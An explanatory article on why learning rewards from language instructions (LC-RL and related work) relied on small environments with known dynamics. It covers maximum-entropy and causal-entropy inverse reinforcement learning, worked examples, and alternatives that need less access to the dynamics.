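# Why rewards learned from language instructions have been confined to small environments with known dynamics

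## What it means to learn a reward from an instruction

In robotics and machine learning, learning a reward from language means turning an instruction such as "go to the fruit bowl" into a reward function, a formula or neural network that scores how well a robot is doing. A second program then looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. This approach is attractive because people find it easy to say what they want but hard to write it as a formula, particularly when the robot's main input is a stream of images. Early methods that inferred such rewards from recorded examples were trained in small simulated worlds whose rules the researchers supplied in full.

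### A robot and a fruit bowl

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents, which are machines that learn to act in ways that collect reward. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called language-conditioned reward learning, or LC-RL. Its example of a robot looking for a fruit bowl in a house can illustrate all the basic terms.

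At any moment the robot and the house are in some *state*. In the simulated houses of Fu and colleagues, the state is the robot's square on the floor grid, the direction it faces and, in tasks that involve carrying something, the object's location. The robot's camera provides an *observation* rather than the state itself. The observation consists of four small pictures, one for each compass direction. The robot has four *actions*: step forward one square, turn left, turn right, and pick up or put down an object.

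The *environment dynamics* are the rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. On a bare floor, a robot told to move forward moves one square unless a wall blocks it. If its wheels sometimes slip on a rug, the outcome there is partly random. The rule has to cover every wall and doorway, so anyone who knows the dynamics of a house also knows its floor plan.

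A *reward function* scores states or actions. For the fruit bowl, it could be little more than a detector that returns a high number when the bowl appears in the robot's view. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and, when they generated example behaviour, gave a reward of 10 for completing a task. With those values, a robot that reaches the bowl in 10 steps gets a discounted reward of $10 \times 0.99^{10}$, about 9.0, and one that takes 25 steps gets about 7.8. The best policy therefore takes a short route, even though the reward function doesn't measure route length.

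If the dynamics are known, a computer can find a good policy by *planning*, which means working out the consequences of actions before the robot moves. Otherwise, the robot has to learn by trial and error: it acts, sees what reward it gets and adjusts. This is slow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) reports that such methods need millions or billions of interactions, and that the results often transfer poorly to tasks only slightly different from those in training.

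### From words to actions, or from words to goals

Many robots that follow instructions use no reward function after training. They run a *language-conditioned policy*, which takes the instruction and the current observation and returns an action. Luketina and colleagues describe this as a common approach since the arrival of deep learning. Such a policy can learn by copying recorded examples. It can also learn by practising and receiving a reward whenever it completes the task, but then somebody has to write the program that recognises completion.

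A program that rewards an agent for following an instruction can be awkward to write. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". Many arrangements satisfy this instruction, because the L can have any position or orientation and irrelevant blue blocks can lie anywhere. To give rewards correctly, the program must determine whether any possible state of the world satisfies any instruction in the language. For ordinary speech, which is often ambiguous, this would require solving language understanding first. So the policy approach does not always remove the need for a reward that depends on language.

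A *language-conditioned reward* is a learned function that takes the instruction as one of its inputs and returns a score, leaving a planner or a learning agent to find the actions. The argument for this approach is that a goal, such as a fruit bowl, looks much the same in every house, while the route to it changes. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues illustrate this on the LC-RL project page with two mazes and the command "go to the green star". The same reward function works in both mazes, but a policy carried over from the first to the second runs into a wall.

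Bahdanau and colleagues independently made the same division, with a reward model that learns what should be done and a policy that learns how to do it. They expected knowledge of what should be done to generalise more strongly. A language-conditioned policy is also fragile, because it has to both understand the command and find its way through the building, and the whole system fails if either ability fails in a new place. A fixed sequence of actions is even more fragile when actions can have random outcomes. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, call such systems brittle because a robot whose wheels slip once is no longer where the sequence requires it to be.

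The argument requires that the instruction describe a goal. "Turn left, walk down the hallway, go through the door" describes a route, so the separation between what to do and how to do it mostly disappears. Fu and colleagues deliberately left such commands out of their experiments because they would have removed the planning from the problem. Even for commands that name a goal, the claim that rewards generalise better is an empirical one. Bahdanau and colleagues present it as an intuition, and the experiments of Fu and colleagues supported it, with copied policies doing worse than learned rewards in unfamiliar houses.

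Fu and colleagues concede that policies have one clear advantage: a trained policy can act immediately, whereas a reward function must first be turned into behaviour. They accept that it may be impossible to train a new policy in each new environment "for time or safety reasons". A robot learning by trial and error in a real kitchen will collide with things. Planning avoids those collisions but can also be slow. In the experiments of Arumugam and colleagues, the conventional planning methods used for comparison needed more than twenty seconds on half of the tasks. Their own system answered within a second on 90% of the tasks, with the help of a hierarchy of subtasks that the researchers had defined in advance. Rewards transfer better than policies, but the work of turning them into behaviour has to be repeated in each new environment.

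### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Somebody could write the fruit bowl detector by hand, and then another for the laptop, the bathroom and every other thing a person might mention. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead learns the reward from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions that carry out an instruction. For example, a person steers the robot from the front door to the fruit bowl, and the recording goes into the training data with the words "go to the fruit bowl".

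Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behaviour from it. The learner usually guesses a reward, works out how a robot pursuing it would move, and compares that with what the demonstrator did. If the robot would head for the sofa but the demonstrator went to the bowl, the learner lowers the reward for the sofa and raises the reward for the bowl. It then repeats the comparison with the corrected guess.

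A single demonstration is seldom enough to identify the reward an instruction describes. If a walk ends at a fruit bowl on the kitchen table, a reward for being in the kitchen explains it about as well as a reward for reaching the bowl. Distinguishing the two requires demonstrations from houses where the bowl is elsewhere, such as on a sideboard in the hall. This is one reason to train a single reward function on many houses and commands at once.

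The middle step, working out how the imagined robot would move, depends on knowing where its actions lead. In *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012) name two ingredients of IRL: demonstrations of expert behaviour and information about the state-transition function, or dynamics. Their setting was Cleanup World, a flat grid of coloured rooms in which an agent pushes toys about. They work through an example by hand in which a demonstration accompanies the command "push the star into the green room". IRL gives a weight of 1.91 to the toy being in the room, 1.12 to the agent touching the toy and 0.80 to the agent being in the room. All three conditions hold when the demonstration ends, but the largest weight is on the toy being in the room, which is what the speaker meant. The numbers are only an illustration, since the full system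 was unfinished.

The experiment used a much simpler version, which was trained on six sentences for two tasks and treated a command as an unordered bag of words. It handled "go to green room" correctly. But given "go with the star to green", it selected the task of going to the green room without the star, even though the grid's dynamics were known, because it gave the word "go" too much weight.

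### Choosing from a designer's list

*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) extended the earlier work with a more complete system. The system learned from commands paired with demonstrations, and could then carry out commands in new environments and on a robot whose actions differed from those used in training. A policy could not have transferred to that robot unaided, because it outputs the actions it was trained on.

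The rewards came from a class that a designer had drawn up beforehand. A related paper of 2014, *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, by MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, sets out the same kind of task model in detail. The designer supplies templates with blanks in them. The template for taking an object to a room is

$$
R(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{blockInRoom}(?o,\,?r) \text{ holds in } s' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
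$$

where $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, $?o$ stands for any movable object and $?r$ for any room. "Take the yellow chair to the red room" selects this template and adds two constraints, that $?o$ is yellow and $?r$ is red. The program then looks at the actual house, finds that only one chair and one room fit, fills in the blanks and hands the finished reward to an off-the-shelf planner.

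The blanks let the same command work in different houses. Arumugam and colleagues describe how a system without them would fail. If it has learned that "the blue room" means room number 1, it goes to the wrong place once the blue and green rooms swap positions. With a blank and a constraint, the system instead looks for whichever room is blue.

The researchers treated getting from English to templates as a translation problem. The program writes each template and its constraints as a string of symbols, such as "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room". IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model from the early 1990s, then gives the probability that a person who wanted that task would have used those English words, and Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of each task given the words. In the version that learned from demonstrations, IRL supplied the training signal by weighting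 each candidate task according to how well it explained the recorded behaviour. In the code notes for *commandsToTasks*, jmacglashan advises users to save the IRL results to disk because that step is often the bottleneck.

This approach had two limits that mattered for later work. The robot could pursue only goals expressible in the designer's templates and predicates, and the agent in the 2014 experiment had just two templates, one for taking an object to a room and one for going to a room. Fu and colleagues later objected to the 2015 system on this ground, calling its class of rewards "extensively hand-designed". The second limit, which drew less comment, was that the 2014 algorithm required a complete description of the environment apart from the reward, including its dynamics. Supplying the dynamics took the researchers almost no effort in a toy house where an agent moves one square at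 a time.

### The sentence from 2019

LC-RL dealt with the first of these limits. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) arranges ways of representing language for robots along a spectrum, from explicit symbols at one end to the learned numerical codes of neural networks at the other. The 2015 system belongs near the symbolic end, and LC-RL sits well towards the other. Fu and colleagues replaced the templates with a neural network that takes in the words of the command and the robot's pictures and returns a reward. No designer has to define "fruit bowl" as a predicate in the reward function; the network has to pick up from demonstrations which features of the pictures go with the words. (It did get some help, since the pictures arrived with each object's category already marked.)

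In their conclusion, Fu and colleagues write that their method "restricts training to tractable domains with known dynamics", and they add in the same sentence that the learned reward can be used in environments whose dynamics are unknown. The rest of the paper suggests that this restriction comes from the choice of algorithm rather than from anything about language. Fu and colleagues explain that they chose an exact form of IRL to separate the problem of learning language from the difficulties of reinforcement learning. They call the requirement "only a training time restriction", which they considered mild because many buildings in which one might train a robot are easy to map.

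The choice was reasonable for an experiment of that date and size. The data covered 76 house layouts and 14 kinds of object, and the pictures were 32 pixels wide. A preset grammar produced every command in the form "go to X" or "move X to Y".

In 2018, Bahdanau and colleagues trained a reward model for instructions without giving it the dynamics, although their environment was a small grid of coloured blocks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) kept IRL but gave up exact planning, and used instructions that people wrote for routes through real buildings. The restriction in the 2019 sentence therefore comes from the exact procedure that Fu and colleagues used, in which a planner must solve a task completely before each correction to the reward.

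## Why fitting the reward requires the environment's dynamics

Fu and colleagues trained LC-RL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which assumes that behaviour becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It turns the loose aim of finding a reward that explains what somebody did into an objective that a computer can optimise in small steps. That objective includes a sum over everything the demonstrator could have done instead, and computing this sum requires the environment's dynamics.

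### How probable a demonstration is

A demonstration is evidence about a goal only because the demonstrator could have gone elsewhere. If every demonstration leaves a six-door hallway through the kitchen door, the kitchen probably matters to the goal, but the same demonstrations would reveal almost nothing if that door were the only exit.

To make this precise, let $\tau$ stand for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ in one run. Its total reward is $R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network. In an environment where actions have no random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues assign each possible trajectory the probability

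$$
P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')} .
$$

The denominator $Z_\theta$ is the *normalising sum*, or partition function, which adds up the weights of all the trajectories that the dynamics allow from the same starting state. The sum leaves out routes through a wall, and opening a door adds the routes that pass through it. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable.

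The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the demonstrated routes, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The principle is to choose the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond those averages, which here has the exponential form. This distribution gives every possible trajectory a nonzero probability, so the learner can still find a reward that fits a trip in which the driver does something improbable, such as missing a turning. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this important for modelling people, who often act imperfectly.

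Maximum-entropy IRL compares whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which separate only after the first junction. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that instead picks a road at each junction, according to the best reward still attainable, gives 50% to the third route and 25% to each of the two that separate later. On taxi trips held out from training, the most likely route under maximum-entropy IRL covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven, against 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gain over the junction-by-junction model is small, but Ziebart and colleagues found it statistically significant.

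### The gradient

Fitting the reward means choosing $\theta$ so that the demonstrations become as probable as possible. For one demonstration $\tau_D$, the logarithm of its probability is

$$
\log P_\theta(\tau_D) = R_\theta(\tau_D) - \log Z_\theta .
$$

The learner can calculate the first term from the recorded demonstration alone. If that were the only term, the learner could improve the score without limit by raising the reward of every state. The second term prevents this, because raising the reward everywhere also raises the weight of every alternative. The demonstration becomes more probable only if its reward rises relative to that of the alternatives.

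To improve $\theta$, the learner needs the gradient, the direction of change that raises this logarithm fastest. Differentiating the second term gives

$$
\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau') = \sum_{\tau'} P_\theta(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau') ,
$$

which is an average over the behaviour that the current reward predicts. Since $R_\theta$ is a sum of rewards for single steps, the terms can be regrouped by state and action. The result, averaged over the demonstrations, is

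$$
\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta = \sum_{s,a}\bigl(\rho^{D}(s,a) - \rho_\theta(s,a)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a) .
$$

Here $\rho^{D}(s,a)$ is the demonstrated *visit frequency*, or how often the demonstrator reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and $\rho_\theta(s,a)$ is the same frequency for an imaginary agent that acts on the current reward. With discounting, a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ visits. The reward rises where the demonstrator goes more often than the imaginary agent and falls where the demonstrator goes less often. When the two frequencies agree everywhere, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

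In the taxi study, the reward was a weighted sum of 22 features of a route, and the gradient reduced to a difference in feature counts. *From Language to Goals* needed a richer function, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The gradient keeps its form, because standard neural-network software computes $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$. However, Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum-entropy justification covers only rewards that are linear in their features, although the method appears to work well with non-linear ones.

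Of the two frequencies in the gradient, the learner can get only $\rho^{D}$ by counting in the recordings. The recordings don't contain $\rho_\theta$, because nobody has ever behaved according to the current, half-trained reward. To get $\rho_\theta$, the learner has to calculate how an agent following that reward would behave, or run such an agent and observe it.

### A backward pass and a forward pass

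The direct calculation would list every trajectory and add up their weights. With four actions and Fu and colleagues' limit of 30 steps, there are $4^{30}$ possible action sequences, or about $10^{18}$. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by using dynamic programming, which works backward from the last step and reuses each partial answer.

The *backward pass* works out how good each action is, given everything that can follow it. In the form that later became standard, it repeats two equations:

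$$
Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} .
$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the *soft Q-value* of an action, its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. $V(s)$, the soft value of a state, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its Q-values. This softened maximum exceeds the largest Q-value, which ordinary planning would use, by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The imaginary agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$, so it usually takes the best action and sometimes a slightly worse one. If no outcome is random, the soft value of the starting state equals $\log Z_\theta$, so the backward pass has summed all $10^{18}$ weights without listing them.

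The *forward pass* works out where this agent goes. It begins with the starting state and moves probability ahead one step at a time:

$$
D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a) ,
$$

where $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. Adding up $\gamma^t D_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ over all steps gives the predicted visit frequency $\rho_\theta(s,a)$.

The backward pass uses the environment dynamics, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, to evaluate actions, and the forward pass uses them to follow the consequences of those actions. Both passes need the dynamics for every state the imaginary agent could reach. A demonstrator who walks straight to the fruit bowl may never enter the bathroom, but the learner still needs a model of where the bathroom door leads, because an agent following the current reward might go there.

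Economists faced the same requirement decades ago. Their dynamic discrete choice models infer people's preferences from series of decisions, such as a worker's choices between job offers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard version of these models is mathematically identical to maximum-entropy IRL. The unpredictable part of a choice comes from unobserved shocks in the economic models and from a bonus for randomness in maximum-entropy IRL, but both lead to the same backward equation, with the same transition probabilities. John Rust's 1987 algorithm, a classical way to fit the economic models, also solves one problem nested inside another. Kang lists estimating transition probabilities among the limits of the classical methods.

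### A corridor with three cells

In a small example, an agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor and makes one move, either left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent ends up in the opposite cell. The reward depends only on the final cell, and the demonstrator's true reward is 2 for the right cell and 0 for the left.

The backward pass gives a Q-value of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.6$ for moving right and $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.4$ for moving left. The difference is 1.2, so the demonstrator chooses right with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.2}) \approx 0.769$. The forward pass then accounts for slips, so the probability that the demonstrator ends on the right is $0.769 \times 0.8 + 0.231 \times 0.2 \approx 0.661$.

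Now suppose a learner sees many such runs but doesn't know the reward. It begins with equal rewards for both cells. An agent with these rewards chooses each direction half the time, so it ends on each side half the time. The gradient for the right cell is the demonstrated frequency minus the predicted one, $0.661 - 0.5 = +0.161$, and for the left cell it is $-0.161$. If the learner adds these amounts to the two rewards, the gap between them becomes 0.32. This changes the predicted behaviour, so the learner must run both passes again to compute the next gradient.

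| Updates made | Reward gap | Predicted to choose right | Predicted to end right | Gradient on the right cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | +0.161 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 54.8% | 52.9% | +0.132 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 66.4% | 59.8% | +0.063 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 75.8% | 65.5% | +0.006 |
| True reward | 2 | 76.9% | 66.1% | 0 |

A larger step would reach the fitted reward sooner, but each new reward would still need its own prediction. The learner recovers only the difference between the rewards, because rewards of 5 and 7 would produce the same behaviour as 0 and 2.

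A learner with the wrong dynamics infers the wrong reward. Suppose it compares final cells, as before, but assumes that moves never fail. It then treats the 66.1% of runs that end on the right as runs where the agent chose right, which gives a reward gap of $\log(0.661/0.339)$, or 0.67. This is a third of the true value, because the learner attributes the slips to a weaker preference for the right cell. In the real corridor, an agent with a gap of 0.67 chooses right only 59.9% of the time and ends there 55.9% of the time, instead of 66.1%.

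The same problem arises if we look at the chosen actions instead of the final cells. If a move succeeds with probability $p$, the difference between the two Q-values is $(2p - 1)$ times the reward gap. A gap of 1.2 with perfectly reliable moves, a gap of 2 with $p = 0.8$ and a gap of 6 with $p = 0.6$ all make the agent choose right 76.9% of the time. We can't tell from the actions alone whether the agent has a weak preference and reliable moves or a strong preference and unreliable ones.

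In larger environments, several rewards can explain the same demonstrations even if the learner knows the dynamics exactly, and these rewards may lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change. According to earlier results summarised in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve this ambiguity.

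### Why chance needs separate treatment

The backward equation above averages the values of the possible next states before anything is exponentiated. Ziebart and colleagues did not do this in 2008. For environments with random outcomes they proposed an approximation, which multiplies the weight of each trajectory by the probabilities of the transitions in it:

$$
P_\theta(\tau) \approx \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z_\theta}\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) .
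$$

The assumption that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour suited a road map, where a car that turns left reliably goes left.

In the corridor, this formula gives an impossible answer. The two trajectories that end on the right have a combined weight of $(0.8 + 0.2)\,e^{2}$, about 7.39, and the two that end on the left have a combined weight of 1. The formula therefore puts the agent on the right 88.1% of the time, but even an agent that always chooses right gets there only 80% of the time. The formula makes a lucky outcome more probable when its reward is high, although the agent can't control whether its move fails.

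Gleave and Toyer give an example with worse consequences. An agent can take a safe path to a goal with reward 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with reward $-100$. The shortcut's average reward is $-49.5$. The 2008 formula treats the agent as if it could choose the shortcut's good outcome for a fixed penalty of $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the bad outcome has almost no effect. If later rewards are discounted heavily enough, the formula predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut.

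Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the error by maximising *causal entropy*, the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows when choosing it. The agent knows the states it has already seen but not the ones to come, so future states cannot influence the choice. Maximising causal entropy leads to the backward equation with the plain average $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$. The 2008 approximation instead uses $\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$, which is never smaller than the average and favours actions with uncertain outcomes. In the corridor it raises the Q-value of moving right from 1.6 to 1.81 and of moving left from 0.4 to 0.82, so the worse action gains more. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the correction as removing a "bonus entropy" that would otherwise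 attract the agent to places where outcomes are unpredictable.

If an environment has no random outcomes, the two versions are identical. Fu and colleagues state the simple exponential formula in their background section but name maximum causal entropy IRL as their method. They take the gradient from Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, which develops the causal version at length.

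The correction requires the learner to know more about the dynamics. If each action always leads to the same next state, the learner only needs to know which state that is, but if chance is involved, it needs the probability of each possible next state, such as the corridor's 0.8. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey list these transition probabilities as "given" in their optimisation problem. Their later paper, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (2013), describes the general method as "estimating an unknown process based on its interactions with a known process". In inverse reinforcement learning, the unknown process is the demonstrator and the known process is the environment.

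### The training loop of LC-RL

LC-RL applies this procedure to many houses and commands with a single shared reward network. Fu and colleagues define a task as one house with one goal, and their training set had 1,004 tasks. Each update has four steps.

1. The program picks a task and loads its command, its demonstrations and the transition rule of its house.
2. The reward network scores the robot's view in every state of that house, in combination with the command and each action.
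3. Q-iteration, which repeats the backward pass until the values settle, finds the best policy for these scores. The forward pass then gives that policy's visit frequencies $\rho^*_\theta$.
4. The program changes the network's weights in the direction
$$
\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\rho^{d}(s,a) - \rho^*_\theta(s,a)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta\bigl(o(s), a, \mathcal{L}\bigr),
$$
where $\rho^{d}$ comes from the demonstrations, $o(s)$ is the view from state $s$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the command.

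If ten demonstrations of the command "go to the cup" all end near the cup, the update raises the score for views like those near the cup when the command contains these words. The network never receives the floor plan or the robot's coordinates, which only the planner uses.

The next update may concern a vase in another house, where the rooms and walls are different, so the planner has to start again with a different transition rule. Even if the program kept its results for the cup, they would be of little use. By the time the cup task comes round again, updates on other tasks have changed the shared weights, and the old Q-values no longer match the reward. Sharing one reward across tasks therefore makes the repeated planning worse. Reward fitting usually involves a single task, with planning as its inner loop, but here the fitting is itself part of a larger loop over houses and commands.

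Fu and colleagues give this nesting as their reason for the restriction. If reinforcement learning had to find the best policy at every update, they write, training "quickly becomes computationally intractable". They therefore trained in tabular environments, which have few enough states for a program to list them all, and supplied the dynamics so that Q-iteration could solve each task exactly. They also used the dynamics to make the demonstrations, computing the best policy for each task and sampling ten runs from it. A person steering the robot could have provided those runs instead, but the algorithm needed the dynamics to compute its gradient.

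### The argument in three premises

The reasoning behind the restriction comes down to three claims:

1. A learner fits a reward by making the demonstrations likely relative to other possible behaviour.
2. Working out that other behaviour requires the dynamics.
3. The learner must work it out again after every update to the reward, so only a cheap exact solver is practical.

If all three claims hold, training is possible only where somebody can supply the dynamics and a computer can solve the resulting planning problem quickly. Some of the claims are more certain than others. The claim about relative likelihood is true of maximum-entropy IRL by definition, but using that method is a choice. The claim about dynamics follows from the two passes, provided that the learner calculates the behaviour instead of observing it. The claim about repetition depends on the mathematical fact that a new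 reward implies new behaviour, and on a practical judgement about what computers and learning algorithms could do in 2019.

Somebody who rejects relative likelihood has to train the reward on a different signal. People could label states as successes or failures, or rank recordings from worse to better. Brown, in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, presents a ranking method called T-REX, which fits the reward so that the better of two recordings usually gets the higher total. A standard formula for such comparisons is

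$$
P(\tau_2 \text{ is better than } \tau_1) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_2)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_2)}} .
$$

This resembles the maximum-entropy formula, but the denominator has two terms instead of $10^{18}$, and both recordings are already in the data. The learner therefore doesn't have to plan, and reward learning becomes ordinary supervised learning. In an Atari driving game, Brown reports, T-REX learned from 12 ranked demonstrations and reached a score of 520, although the best demonstration had scored only 84. However, someone has to provide the additional ranks or labels, and Brown warns that a reward trained this way can overfit to features that merely happen to accompany success.

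The learner can also compare the demonstrations with other behaviour without a written transition rule, by having an agent act in a real or simulated environment and counting where it goes. Brown lists several easy sources of such alternative trajectories, including random behaviour, noisy copies of the demonstrations and the agent's current policy. These samples don't follow the distribution that the gradient requires, so the learner corrects for this by weighting each trajectory by $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/q(\tau)$, where $q(\tau)$ is the probability with which the sampling policy produced it. Gleave and Toyer describe guided cost learning, which works this way, and adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other. They caution that the theory behind these methods holds fully only if outcomes are not random. The agent also needs an environment in which it may act badly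 while it learns.

Another way to weaken the second claim is to estimate the dynamics from data, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) proposes. This is easy in the corridor, because the share of rightward moves that end on the right gives an estimate of the 0.8. It is harder in a house, because the backward pass requires the dynamics of every door, and ten walks straight to the cup provide no information about most of them.

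The third claim still describes common practice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between two coupled steps. Gleave and Toyer call it "extremely expensive" to solve the task by reinforcement learning each time the reward changes. But a learner may not need a complete solution each time. Guided cost learning takes only a few steps of policy improvement after each change to the reward, so its policy is never quite optimal for the current reward.

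Such shortcuts can reduce accuracy. In the experiments of *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an exact algorithm learned better rewards than approximate ones and also handled a large real-world dataset of driver behaviour. Exact solutions also exist outside grids. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived one for machines whose motion is a linear function of state and action plus Gaussian noise, with quadratic rewards. They tested it on a simulated helicopter that had to hover, using five imperfect flights as demonstrations, and the resulting controller performed at least as well as the demonstrations. An exact solver that needs little computation therefore requires a convenient mathematical structure, such as a short list of states or linear dynamics with quadratic rewards.

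A more radical approach removes the loop altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, first train a diffusion policy, a network that imitates the demonstrator by gradually turning random noise into an action. If the demonstrator behaves as maximum-entropy theory assumes, this network also reveals how the soft Q-value changes when the action changes slightly. The method reconstructs Q and V from that information and then rearranges the backward equation to obtain the reward,

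$$
r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') .
$$

The transition probabilities still appear in the equation, but the method works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and doesn't need a written rule for them. On simulated maze, kitchen, hand-manipulation and block-pushing tasks, it trained two to three times as fast as the fastest alternatives and recovered rewards about as well or better. Chen and colleagues did not use language instructions, and their method relies on small changes to continuous actions, such as the movement of a joint. It therefore could not be applied directly to the robot in LC-RL, which has four discrete actions.

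## What "known dynamics" and "tractable" each mean

The phrase "tractable domains with known dynamics" combines two conditions. "Known" means the learner can find out where actions lead, and "tractable" means a computer can feasibly do exact planning once the learner has that information. LC-RL's simulated houses met both conditions, but many environments meet only one. The rules of Go are completely known, but the game has too many positions for any computer to list. A short corridor is small enough for a computer to plan a route in milliseconds, but a robot that has never been there can't tell where the doors lead.

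### Degrees of access to the dynamics

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, classify access to the dynamics by two properties. The first is whether the learner can ask about any state in any order or must continue from the state its last action led to. The second is whether it gets the probability of every possible next state or just one next state drawn at random. Separating simulators from the real world and adding recorded data gives five main forms of access, listed here from strongest to weakest.

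| Access | What the learner can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full transition table | Look up the probability of every next state, for every state and action | A grid house with a written rule for every move, wall and slip |
| Simulator that can be set to any state | Choose any state and action, and see one resulting state | A program that can place the robot on any square |
| Simulator that only restarts | Begin at a starting state and act forward from there | A program that always starts the robot at the front door |
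| Live interaction | Act forward in the real environment | A real robot in a real house |
| Recorded data alone | Study transitions that somebody else collected | Logs of a robot's earlier walks |

LC-RL uses the full table, because its planner averages over all the possible next states of every action. A simulator that the learner can set to any state, which theorists call a *generative model*, is nearly as good. If no outcome is random, one query for each state and action recovers the whole table, so a house with 30,000 states and four actions would take 120,000 queries. Random outcomes require more. To estimate the corridor's 0.8 success rate with a standard error of one percentage point, the learner needs about 1,600 attempts at the same move. Even so, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a generative model separates learning from exploration, since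 the learner can query a state without first having to reach it.

Setting a simulator to an arbitrary state can be difficult. According to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023), the learner would have to know which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are valid frames of a video game. Saving the simulator's state during a run and returning to it later is much easier. This *local access* lets the learner revisit any state it has already reached, so it falls between the second and third rows of the table.

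Local access can make a large difference. Yin and colleagues tested it on Deep Sea, a benchmark designed to make exploration hard. Many of their agents solved it easily when they could return to states whose value was uncertain, but got no reward when they could only restart. The ability to return to such states also let a fairly simple agent score higher than humans on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for its distant rewards. Yet *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that almost all research on algorithms uses simulators as if they could only run forward from the start.

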